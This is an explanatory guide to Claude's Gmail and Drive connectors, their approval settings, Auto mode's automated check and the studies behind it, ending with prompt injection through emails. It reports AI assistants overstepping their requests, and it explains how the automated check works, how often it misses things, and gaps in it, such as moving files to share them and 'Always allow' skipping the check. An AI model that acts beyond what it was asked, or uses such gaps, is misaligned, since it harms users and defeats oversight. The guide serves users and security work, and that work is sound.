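Drive users can also let anyone with the link open a file without signing in. Google and Anthropic don't explain whether Claude can do this with share_file, or whether people it shares a file with get the notification email that Drive normally sends. It is safest to give Claude the person's address and role, as in "share this with dana@example.com as a viewer", and to check afterward that the person has received the link.

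Sharing a folder gives people access to everything in it, except subfolders with limited access. Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* explains that people who can open the parent folder can see that such a subfolder exists, but only those with direct access can open it. Claude's create_file tool has a setting for creating one. Users could once also hide particular files in a shared folder, but Google ended this on 22 September 2025, according to Pima Community College's *Google Drive Sharing Permissions Changes* (2025).

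### Moving a file

Moving a file can change access for people who could open it only through its folder. According to Google's *Moving content from Drive shared folders*, the file loses the permissions it inherited from the old folder and inherits those of the new one. Permissions granted on the file itself stay in place.

Suppose Tom, the colleague from the email example, can open a project folder, and Dana, the client, has direct access to one file in it. If Claude moves the file to a private folder, Tom loses access but Dana keeps hers. If Claude moves the studio's fee notes to a folder Dana can open, she can read them, even though Claude never used share_file. Blocking share_file therefore doesn't fully prevent Claude from giving people access to files.

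When people move a file out of a shared folder in Drive itself, Drive warns them first and offers to undo the move afterward. Google doesn't mention a warning or an undo option for moves by AI applications. Its examples of actions that need approval on the Drive server include sharing and trashing but not moving, although the list may be incomplete. Drive's activity history shows who moved a file and when. Claude acts through the user's account, so the move presumably appears there under the user's name.

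### Trashing a file

According to Google, a file stays in the trash for 30 days, and then Drive deletes it forever. Emptying the trash deletes it sooner. Google says a file may be recoverable even after that, but users shouldn't count on it. Neither tool list includes a tool for restoring files, so users will probably have to do this themselves in Drive.

If the user owns a shared file, other people can still open it while it is in the trash, and Google's *Stop, limit, or change sharing* warns that they can make a copy until the user permanently deletes it. Removing the recipient's access in Drive's sharing menu is a better way to undo a mistaken share than trashing the file.

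### An example: tidying a project folder

Nina, who runs the design studio, asks Claude to "tidy the project folder and share the final report with the client". She owns the folder, which Tom and Leo, a freelance illustrator, can also open. It holds three drafts of the report, two files called "Final report", notes on fees and some of Leo's illustrations.

Claude finds the folder and lists its contents. For each file, Google's server can return the owner, the date of the last change, and whether Nina may edit, move or trash it. Claude can't tell from these details what Nina means by "tidy". She may want the drafts moved to a subfolder or trashed.

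Claude creates a subfolder called "Archive" for the drafts. It then trashes the older "Final report" and shares the newer one with Dana as a viewer.

| Step | How Nina can undo it | What she may not be able to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Create "Archive" | Trash the empty folder | Nothing |
| Move the drafts there | Move them back | Anything that people who gained access have read or copied |
| Trash the older report | Restore it within 30 days | Permanent deletion after 30 days |
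| Share the newer report | Remove Dana's access | Anything Dana has read, downloaded or copied |

The move is harmless if "Archive" is inside the project folder, because the same people can still open the drafts. If Claude creates "Archive" elsewhere in Nina's Drive, Tom and Leo may lose access.

Sharing is the riskiest step. The newer "Final report" might be a working copy that Tom changed after Nina finished the real one. Claude could also share the whole project folder by mistake, which would let Dana read the fee notes. Nina can remove Dana's access within a minute of noticing, but that doesn't help if Dana has already read the notes.

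Nina would do better to split the request in two. She can first ask Claude to list the changes it plans to make, which also gives her a record of where each file was. Once the folder is in order, she can ask Claude to share the report, identifying it by its exact name or link.

Dana will also see any later changes to the report, since she has access to the original. If Nina wants her to have a version that stays the same, Claude can share a copy instead. Unless Claude chooses otherwise, Google's tool names the copy "Copy of Final report" and puts it in the same folder, or in Nina's main Drive folder if she can't add files there. With an eligible work account, Nina can set an end date for Dana's access in Drive.

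### Other people's files and shared drives

Leo owns his illustrations, even though they are in Nina's folder. Google's programming interface lets an application trash a file in someone's personal Drive only if that person owns it, so Claude probably can't trash Leo's files for Nina. If Nina deletes one herself, it disappears from her Drive, but other people can still open it.

Moving Leo's files is easier. Nina can move them from a shared folder to her own Drive if she can edit them and Leo hasn't turned off editors' right to change permissions. Claude can therefore cut off Tom's access to a file by moving it, even if neither Nina nor Tom owns it.

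Many organizations use shared drives, where files belong to the team's drive rather than to one person. According to Google's *How file access works in shared drives*, every member can view all the files except those in folders with limited access. Contributors can share individual files by default, but sharing a folder requires at least Content manager access. So does trashing a file through the programming interface. Google's technical documents call the Content manager role "fileOrganizer".

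Moving a file into a shared drive can be hard to reverse. According to Google's *Move files & folders into shared drives*, people can by default move in only files they own, and they give up ownership when they do. Moving a file back out requires Manager access, so an employee who moves a report into the team's drive may have to ask a Manager to return it. Nobody can move in a file that belongs to someone outside the organization. Google and Anthropic don't make clear whether Claude can move files between a personal Drive and a shared one, so it's safer to try this with an unimportant file first.

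### Limits on sharing outside an organization

According to Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization*, a Google Workspace administrator can stop employees from sharing files with outsiders, allow outside sharing only with certain domains, such as a client's, or have Drive warn users before they share a file outside the organization.

Claude is bound by the user's permissions, so if Nina's administrator had banned outside sharing, Claude's attempt to share the report with Dana should fail. A warning is less reliable protection because Claude may not show it to the user.

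Managers can set separate limits on a shared drive, such as blocking outside sharing. People outside the organization then lose access to files there, but their permissions remain, so they regain access if a Manager lifts the block. Someone who finds that Claude has shared a file with the wrong client should therefore remove that client's permission, even if a block currently prevents the client from opening it.

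Google's server can also report whether a file is already shared outside the organization. Users can ask Claude to check this before it moves or shares a large folder.

### Editing Docs, Sheets and Slides beside the chat

The Drive connector manages whole files. To change a paragraph or a cell, Claude uses separate connectors for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, according to Anthropic. An Owner who restricts sharing and trashing in Drive therefore has to decide separately whether Claude may edit the files' contents.

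After turning on these connectors, the user can paste a link to a file or ask Claude to create a new one. A request for a new file has to mention Google, because if the user just asks for "a document", Claude makes a file to download. The Google file opens in a pane beside the chat, where the user and Claude can both work on it. The pane works on the web in Chrome, and in Claude Desktop if the user has turned on the built-in browser. Elsewhere, the user can open the file in Google.

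The pane needs its own Google sign-in. On the web, it uses the account already signed in to the browser, which may be a personal account when Claude is connected to a work one. If the accounts don't match, Claude points this out and offers to switch.

Claude rereads the file before each change, but Anthropic still advises checking the result if several people are editing. Claude can't add charts to Slides, and its edits to Slides may not appear live in the pane.

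The editing tool on Google's Docs server can replace every instance of a phrase in a document at once. If Nina asks Claude to change the delivery date in the report from 14 to 21 January, replacing every "14 January" would also change the sentence that records the date she and Dana originally agreed on. Dana already has access to the report, so she could see the error before Nina corrects it.

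## Who approves an action and who can waive approval

When the new Gmail and Drive actions launched in August 2026, Claude asked for approval before each one by default. A user on an individual plan could turn these prompts off without anyone else's permission. On a Team or Enterprise plan, an Owner first had to let members turn them off, and each member then had to choose to do so.

The same rules apply in Manual mode, where Claude asks before each action, but not in Auto mode. Anthropic's statement "You control when it needs your approval" was fully true only for individuals, because on a business account an Owner may already have decided when Claude needs approval.

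### What individual users can change

Every tool on a connector has its own permission. According to Engadget, Claude's settings divide the Gmail tools into two groups. Read-only tools start at "Always allow", so Claude can search a mailbox and open threads without asking. Write and delete tools, which include replying, creating a label and marking a message as spam, start at "Needs approval". The user can switch any tool between "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block".

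Sending, replying and forwarding are separate tools, so a user can let Claude reply without asking but still require approval for every forward, since a forward may disclose a whole thread. A user who blocks only send_message may not realize that Claude can still send email by replying or forwarding.

Users can also change a whole group at once, which is riskier. A person who is tired of approving labels might set all the write tools to "Always allow", which would also waive approval for sending, trashing and creating filters. Anthropic's instructions don't cover which permission a tool gets if Google adds it to the group later. On its developer platform, Anthropic requires approval by default for tools from MCP servers, so that new ones don't run without it.

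### Keeping approval for one tool

By late November 2026, Anthropic was introducing a stricter setting called "Always ask". In Manual mode, it works like "Needs approval". In Auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" can run without a prompt, but Claude still asks before using one set to "Always ask". The same is true in Skip mode, where Claude otherwise acts without asking and without checks on its actions.

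Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives sending email as an example of a tool that a user may want to control this way. The option is on the connector's Permissions tab, on the web or in Claude Desktop. It is rolling out gradually to the paid plans, so some users won't see it yet. An organization's settings take priority over it.

Nina, who runs the design studio from the earlier examples, would need to set send_message, reply and forward to "Always ask" to cover all her outgoing email. In Drive, she would need the same setting for share_file and trash_file, and probably for update_file, which Claude seems to use for moving files. She could leave the settings for the labeling tools unchanged.

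Nina could easily undo the "Always ask" setting by accident, because tapping "Always allow" later in a chat or on her phone overrides it. Anthropic also warns that the setting isn't fully supported in research or in Dispatch, a feature for giving Claude tasks from a phone. Anthropic says Claude "is built to ask" before each use, which is weaker than a guarantee.

### What an Owner decides

An Owner can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for the whole organization, and Anthropic says members can't override the choice. The Owner's setting is the most permissive one members can choose. "Always allow" lets members turn off their own approval prompts, which otherwise stay on. Under "Needs approval", members can't turn them off, and "Blocked" makes the tool unavailable.

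Auto mode overrides a member's own "Needs approval" setting, but Anthropic says that actions in this mode still won't run without asking if an Owner requires approval for the organization.

Suppose Nina's studio has a Team plan and she is its Owner. She blocks forwarding, requires approval for sending and replying, and allows labeling. Tom, another member of the plan, can then let Claude label his mail without asking, but he has to approve each email before Claude sends it. The approval prompt goes to Tom, and Anthropic describes no setting that would send it to Nina or another manager. A law firm that wants a partner to check every letter to a client would therefore have to block the sending tools, let Claude save drafts, and arrange the review itself.

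An Owner can keep a connector read-only by blocking all its write and delete tools, as Anthropic recommends in its training course.

Anthropic's guide doesn't give the default setting for a newly enabled connector, so an Owner should check the Tools tab before telling staff the connector is ready. If the tab is empty, the Owner has to connect a personal account to the service first.

### Roles on Enterprise plans

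Since 28 May 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to use custom roles to limit connectors and individual tools for particular groups. For example, a company can let its sales staff, but not its interns, send email through Claude. Team plans don't have custom roles.

If a member has several roles, Claude uses the most permissive one for each tool. It then applies that role's setting or the organization's, whichever is stricter. The table follows Anthropic's description.

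| Organization's setting | Member's most permissive role | What the member can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Always allow | Always allow, ask or never |
| Always allow | Needs approval | Ask or never |
| Needs approval | Always allow | Ask or never |
| Always allow or Needs approval | Blocked | Nothing, because the tool is unavailable |
| Blocked | Any | Nothing, because the tool is unavailable |

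No role can take away a permission that another role grants, which can surprise administrators. If the interns' role blocks sending email and the sales role allows it, an intern who joins the sales group can send email. Administrators can check for this with "View effective role", which shows a member's combined permissions and the role that grants each one.

Custom roles apply only to members whose role in Claude is "Custom". Owners and Admins always see every connector, so an Owner who tests a custom role's limits with their own account may wrongly conclude that the limits don't work.

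Anyone whose role allows them to manage "Identity & Access" can also change these limits, because they can edit roles, including their own, and can give a role the powers of an Owner. Anthropic advises customers to reserve this permission for trusted security and IT administrators.

Anthropic enforces the connector limits on its own servers, so they apply on the web, on phones and in Claude Code, its programming tool. If the permissions fail to load, Claude can't use the tools until they load. The limits don't cover a connector that a member runs on their own computer, so the company would have to rely on the Google administrator's controls over outside apps.

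### Extra approval in Cowork

Claude Cowork, the part of Claude that handles longer tasks with many steps, has another organization-wide setting, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. It determines whether members may skip approval for tools that can change something. While it is off, which is the default, members must approve these tools in each task, even if the organization's tool settings and every role are set to "Always allow". Claude also ignores any "Always allow" choices that members saved earlier for these tools.

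Approval "per task" may cover more than one action. If Tom asks Claude to send year-end notes to 30 clients, his approval of the first note might also cover the other 29. Anthropic doesn't say whether it does, so Tom should read the wording of the button before he clicks it.

Cowork also requires the user's approval before it permanently deletes files. Moving a Drive file to the trash isn't permanent deletion, so this protection may not cover it.

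Anthropic is merging Cowork with ordinary chat. On business plans, the combined version is available if the organization has turned it on. Anthropic's article on the approval setting is written for organizations that keep the two separate, so an Owner who switches to the combined version should test whether Claude still asks before sending email.

### Google's risk labels

Cowork exempts read-only tools from the extra approval, but only if the connector labels them as read-only. Google labels its Workspace tools with four hints about what each tool can do. The table shows the hints for saving a Gmail draft and for a tool that posts a message in Google Chat, the latter taken from Google's reference for its messaging service.

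| Hint | What "yes" means | Save a Gmail draft | Post in Google Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No |
| Destructive | The tool can do more than add things | No | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No |
| Open world | The tool can reach outside parties | No | Yes |

Google doesn't class posting a message as destructive, however much trouble the message causes, because posting adds content without erasing any. Google says at least one Drive tool that makes changes has the same four labels as the Chat tool. If Google labels Gmail's sending tools the same way, an application that asked for approval only before destructive actions would send email without asking. The "open world" hint would be a better trigger for approval.

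The third hint matters if a connection fails. Posting a message isn't idempotent, so if an application receives no reply and tries again, the recipient may get the message twice.

Google writes that applications can use the labels to decide when to ask the user, but that most applications treat them as untrusted. This caution makes sense because a server's developer writes the labels, and a careless or dishonest developer could mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. Claude relies on the labels to some extent, as the Cowork exemption shows. For Gmail and Drive, the user is trusting Google's labels, which is less risky than trusting an unknown developer's. Anthropic says most custom connectors have no labels, so members have to approve even the tools that only read data when they use these connectors in Cowork.

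### Google's own confirmation requests

Google's servers can also issue confirmation requests. In a passage about service accounts, which let a company's software act for its employees, Google says its Workspace servers "still return" confirmation requests for sensitive tool calls. The word "still" implies that they do so for ordinary users too.

The requests use elicitation, a Model Context Protocol feature that lets a server ask the user for information during a tool call. Google sends a form, which the application has to display. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification leaves the design to the application, so the same request could look quite different in Claude and in another assistant.

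Neither company makes clear whether Claude users see these forms. Anthropic's article on the Google connectors mentions only Claude's own prompt. It also says that in Auto mode Claude can act without asking the user, which would be wrong if Google's form appeared before every email, so most users probably don't see it. Claude may connect in a way that avoids the forms, as Google allows for Drive, or may handle them without showing them to the user.

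Users can test this by setting send_message to "Always allow" in Manual mode and asking Claude to email their own address. If a confirmation still appears, it probably comes from Google. Until they try this, they should assume Claude's prompt is the only one.

### What the user can check in the prompt

Anthropic doesn't describe exactly what the approval prompt shows for an email. It could show the details Claude supplies when saving a draft, such as the addresses, text and any attachments. It's worth reading the addresses first, because the user can't correct a mistake there after sending.

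The approval prompt may leave out the earlier emails quoted below a reply, because Google adds them to a draft only after Claude makes its request. If the reply tool works the same way, Nina might see her new text but not the quoted emails.

An email can also contain both a plain and a formatted version of its text, and most email programs display the formatted one. Claude supplies the two separately, and Google's description doesn't require them to match. If the prompt showed only the plain version, Nina could approve one text and Dana could read another. This is unlikely in an ordinary email, but it is a reason to be careful with one that contains a price table or a contract term.

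A user can easily check an attachment's name but not its contents. For Drive, the important details are the file, the person and the role. The tools identify files by ID, a long string of characters, so if the prompt doesn't show a file's name, the user should deny the request and ask Claude for a link to the file.

For an important email, Nina can avoid these problems by asking for a draft, checking the quoted text, formatting and attachments in Gmail, and clicking "Send" there herself. Engadget suggests that users can also tell Claude to send the draft, but Anthropic's directory lists no separate tool for this, so Claude might have to submit the text again as a new email, which could differ from the draft she checked.

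### Scheduled tasks

Users on paid plans can have Claude repeat a task every hour, day or week. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, these tasks run on Anthropic's servers, even when the user's computer is asleep. The user may therefore not be there to approve an email.

Each scheduled task has its own approval mode, which the user can change later. If the task needs a tool set to "Always ask", it may wait for the user's answer or finish without the tool. A weekly report could therefore be ready on time but never reach the client. The user can open the session on a phone and answer, but only if they notice that Claude is waiting.

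To avoid the wait, the user can set the task to Manual and choose "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks. Unlike the usual approval, this one covers emails that Claude has not written yet. Suppose Nina schedules a progress update to Dana every Friday, reads the first one, and allows all future runs. In the sixth week, the project folder contains a note about a dispute with the printer, and Claude includes it in the update. Claude can send that email without asking Nina again because her approval in the first week covers it.

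Scheduling a draft would be safer. Saving one also needs approval by default, but Nina can allow it for all runs with little risk, since Dana won't receive anything until Nina sends it. Sending it takes Nina a minute each Friday.

Claude Code has a similar feature called routines, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says that users can't choose an approval mode for routines and that routines show no approval prompts while they run. The user chooses the connectors when creating a routine, so the simplest precaution is to leave out Gmail and Drive unless the routine needs them. On Enterprise plans, administrators can use custom roles to withhold scheduled tasks and routines. Anthropic applies an organization's connector limits in Claude Code, so a "Needs approval" setting should also stop a routine from sending email, though Anthropic doesn't describe this case directly.

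Anthropic is stricter in Slack, a workplace messaging service where colleagues can give Claude tasks in a shared channel. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* says Claude uses a person's own connectors only for that person's requests. For routines and other work it starts itself in a channel, Claude uses the channel's own access. A routine in a Slack channel therefore can't send email from a member's connected Gmail account, though a routine in Claude Code may be able to.

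### Approval in comparable products

Claude's Microsoft 365 connector gives administrators more of the decision. Its sending tools arrived in July 2026 and stayed off until administrators had approved them both at Microsoft and in Claude. Anthropic did not change the existing read and search tools, so a company that did nothing kept a read-only connector.

Anthropic describes no such step for Gmail. Many Owners had probably enabled the connector when Claude could only read and draft, and members' existing Google permissions may already have covered sending. A company could therefore have gained the sending tools without anyone deciding to add them. In that case, the approval prompt was the main protection, at least until the Owner reviewed the tool settings.

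According to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, the company's competing assistant, Work, asks for approval before any action that creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside service, including sending email through Gmail or Outlook. As in Claude, users can approve one action or choose "Always allow". That choice lasts only for the session in Work, but in Claude it lasts until the user changes it back. Someone who waives approval in Claude may therefore still be sending unreviewed email months later.

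## How Auto mode replaces the approval prompt with an automated check

Since late October 2026, new sessions for many paying Claude users have started in Auto mode. In this mode, an automated check decides whether Claude can send an email, so users no longer see an approval prompt first. Anthropic bases its case for the change on tests with programming commands, in which the check stopped far more dangerous actions than people did. It has published no comparable results for email, so the case there is weaker.

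### When Auto mode became the default

Auto mode comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where Claude can need permission for dozens of commands in a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the aim was to let people start a large task and walk away. Anthropic first released it as a preview for Team customers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed the switch for 9to5Mac that day. Four days later, Anthropic announced that Claude could send Gmail messages and described the approval prompt as the default for email, although it was no longer the default for new Claude Code sessions on those plans.

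The table shows how the default spread. The August entry for Chrome comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, and the November entry from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Where new sessions start in Auto mode |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team |
| By late August | The Cowork side panel in Chrome |
| By 21 October | Claude Science, another Anthropic app |
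| From the week of 26 October | Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |
| By 12 November | Interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The late October change matters most for Gmail users, but it was easy to miss. Anthropic announced it on 22 October in a note at the top of the August post about Claude Code, which people who use Claude for email have little reason to read. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for it.

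On Enterprise plans, new tasks in the main apps still start in Manual mode, and Anthropic has promised to email administrators before that changes. So Claude might ask an Enterprise employee for approval before sending an email from a chat but not from Claude Code, unless the organization requires approval for the tool. Anthropic doesn't list the Free plan among those where Auto mode is the default, so free users probably still get the approval prompt.

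### How the support article changed

Anthropic took longer to update its support article on the Google connectors. In the 29 October copy, Anthropic still wrote that Claude asks for approval before each send by default, and did not mention Auto mode. That was the week of the rollout, so the description was already wrong for some readers.

By 27 November, Anthropic had added the words "outside Auto mode" to the descriptions of sending email and of sharing, moving and trashing files, and to its note about Google's sign-in screen. In October, Anthropic had written in that note that Claude sends email only with "explicit approval by default". In November, this was true only for people who weren't in Auto mode.

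The newer copy also warns that the check "can miss risky actions." The October copy described approval as the default, but people who want to approve actions themselves now have to change a setting.

### What happens when Claude sends an email

Suppose Nina is in Auto mode and has never changed her Gmail settings. She asks Claude to email Dana that the report is ready. Claude writes the email and calls the sending tool, and the check reviews the call. If the check finds nothing risky, Gmail sends the email. Nina sees no prompt, so she may first see the final wording in her Sent folder.

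If the check blocks the email, Gmail sends nothing. According to Anthropic, Claude then looks for a safer way to finish the task, or pauses and asks the user. Anthropic gives no example for email, but Claude might leave out an attachment or save a draft. Nina should review what Claude did instead, since it may not be what she asked for.

If the automated check repeatedly blocks Claude's actions, Claude goes back to asking permission for each step. In Claude Code, this happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic gives no thresholds for the other apps. At Gusto, a customer Anthropic cites, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic has not published a similar figure for email.

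The check covers only some actions, depending on the permission the user has given each tool. This table, based on Anthropic's Cowork guide, shows when it runs.

| Tool's permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without a check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
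| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Anyone who set a tool to "Always allow" to avoid approval prompts before Auto mode became the default may now be skipping the automated check without realizing it. Suppose Tom chose that setting for send_message in September. When his sessions began to start in Auto mode, his emails skipped both the prompt and the check, while Nina, who had never changed the setting, got the check. The exception for destructive tools may not help Tom, because Google may not label the sending tools as destructive.

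Tom can fix this by setting the tool back to "Needs approval". In Auto mode, the check will then review his emails, and the prompts will rarely come back. Anthropic wrote in its late-August guide for Chrome that "every action still gets reviewed" in Auto mode, so people who learned about the mode there may not expect the exception.

If Claude works in Gmail through a web browser instead of the connector, the check has access to the latest screenshot of the page. Anthropic can keep a copy of that screenshot, including any mail on the screen, in its record of the check.

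### Returning to Manual mode

The user can change modes at any time, even during a task, with the selector in the message box. Some versions of the apps call Manual mode "Manually approve" and Auto mode "Automatically approve". Manual mode was previously called "Ask before acting".

Claude remembers the chosen mode for each browser or app. If Nina picks Manual on her laptop, new conversations there keep starting in Manual, but she should check her phone separately. On a Team plan, according to Anthropic, an Owner can make Manual the starting mode or remove Auto mode. If the starting mode changes, members who have already picked a mode keep it.

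"Always ask" suits people who like Auto mode for most work but want to see each email before it goes out. The setting applies only to the tool the user chose, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information with another tool.

Another, less obvious drawback is that the user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool. Anthropic doesn't describe any setting where an email goes through the check and then to the user for approval. Nina has to choose between her own review and the automated check, so it matters how good each one is.

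### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

The best-known evidence is a study Anthropic ran before changing the default in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if approved.

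Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and let through only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

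Requiring approval from both the tester and Auto mode's check would have stopped 943 commands, only slightly more than the check alone, because testers refused only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. By comparison, they refused about 15% of the commands it blocked.

Fatigue explains only part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands. Even early in a session, they stopped only about 17% of them, and that fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

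The study has some weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% is weak evidence of how the check handles dangerous commands in general. Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate for this comparison, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

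The comparison is with a typical tester rather than a careful one. In March 2026, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

### Approval rates and harm in real sessions

Anthropic's figures from everyday use of Claude Code are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, although it concedes that most of the commands are probably safe. If 97 in 100 commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97 of them, so the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users read the prompts.

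Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. They may do so because they prefer a different approach, not because the plans are dangerous, but they have evidently read them. People do object when Claude shows them something they can understand and have an opinion about.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. For them, Auto mode adds a check where there was none. It would do the same for someone who set Gmail's sending tools to "Always allow" in August and now returns them to "Needs approval".

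Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode.

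These are shares of flagged sessions, so the risk in an ordinary session is presumably far lower. People also chose their own mode, so some of the gap could exist because those who kept manual approval were doing riskier work. The tester study doesn't have this problem, since the tester and the check judged the same command, but its dangerous commands were artificial. Together, the two results make a good case that Auto mode is safer than manual approval for most Claude Code users.

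### Whether the results apply to email

Anthropic wrote in its October note that the data in the post is "specifically for Claude Code". The company says it used the findings to strengthen Auto mode across its products, but that doesn't show how the check performs on email.

People can probably judge emails better than commands, because it's often unclear what a command will do. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about AI agents and files, uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. One example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. A three-line email to Dana is easier to judge, because Nina knows Dana and what they agreed, and can see whether the date is right. In this respect, an email is more like the plans that users often reject than the commands they nearly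 always approve.

Two studies from 2026 tested people on office and personal tasks, and in both, people refused actions more often than Anthropic had found. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

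*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested 80 volunteers on requests involving email, cloud documents and purchasing. Participants using an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

| Study | Tasks | Bad requests per person | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
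| Yan, approval of every action | Email, calendar and travel | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Email, documents and purchasing | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |

The share of requests that were bad, shown in the third column, may explain much of why people seem to judge emails three or four times as well as commands. When a third or half of all requests are bad, people quickly learn to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Real email is probably closer to that, since most of what Claude proposes to send will be fine. The studies also differ in what they count as bad. One of Yan's seven actions was buying travel insurance for $12, which overstepped but posed little danger.

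In Yan's study, 27 of the 34 participants who were asked to approve each action refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, but only 4 refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. An unrequested email to a client could look just as helpful as that call, so Nina might well approve it.

People who choose to be asked may still approve actions they should reject. Another group in the study wrote its own rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, these participants approved 67% of them. Someone who turns on "Always ask" for Gmail still has to read each email before approving it to catch a bad one.

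Hossain and colleagues found that the contents of the approval prompt strongly affect how often people approve unsafe requests. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor summary totals only, and the assistant attaches a file built from the full invoice records. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so a user who sees an ordinary prompt has no reason to refuse. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests with such a prompt, 43% when they could also see the exact details of the action, and 33% with the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. With a summary of the consequences, they approved 24%, although the difference between the summary and the log could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and participants refused slightly more legitimate requests.

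There is less evidence about automated checks on email, but it is fairly encouraging. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from, and it caught 89% of 120 violations in the same kinds of tasks. In Yan's study, a Claude model reviewed one group's actions and referred all seven excessive ones to the users, who still made the final decision and stopped only 53.9% of them. Neither system is Anthropic's Auto mode. The monitor had a detailed record of the user's restrictions, and Yan's model did not block any actions itself. Still, both results suggest that an automated check can spot bad actions in office work that people would let through.

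The harder problem is that the check and the user look for different things. In Claude Code, Anthropic designed the check to block actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment." Every email to a client is irreversible and goes outside, so for email the check has to rely on other signs, such as whether the user asked for the message or whether it contains data that shouldn't leave. Such signs wouldn't obviously lead it to block a polite email that gives Dana the wrong delivery date, but Nina would probably notice the date if she read the email first.

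For work with real consequences, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider Manual mode. One of its three examples is "messages sent as you", which includes Gmail messages. For emails to clients, employers or officials, "Always ask" on the three sending tools is therefore the better choice for anyone who will read the prompts, while Auto mode is better for someone who would click "Allow once" without reading.

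### Outside testing and criticism

Outside companies have tested Auto mode, though at Anthropic's request and on programming or browser tasks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks planting artificial attacks in coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned another company to evaluate prompt injection.

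Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

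Willison would rather run agents without access to the data or tools that could do harm. Blocking Gmail's three sending tools partly achieves this. The block applies in every mode, so it doesn't depend on the automated check or on how carefully the user reads a prompt.

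## Hidden instructions in emails and files

Once Nina has connected Gmail, Claude may read email from anyone who knows her address. Someone could send her an email containing instructions for Claude, hoping that Claude will follow them as if they came from her. Nina may never notice the instructions, because they could be far down a long message or in a part of a file that people rarely look at.

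Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as text. If Nina asks for a summary of the week's inquiries, Claude gets her request and the inquiries in the same context. An ordinary mail program displays a message without acting on its wording, but Claude has to judge which text is Nina's instructions and which is only material to read. An attacker tries to make Claude judge wrongly.

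OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this an indirect attack, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The instructions arrive in an email, a file or a web page, and the user is usually the victim, whereas in a direct attack users themselves try to override the model's rules.

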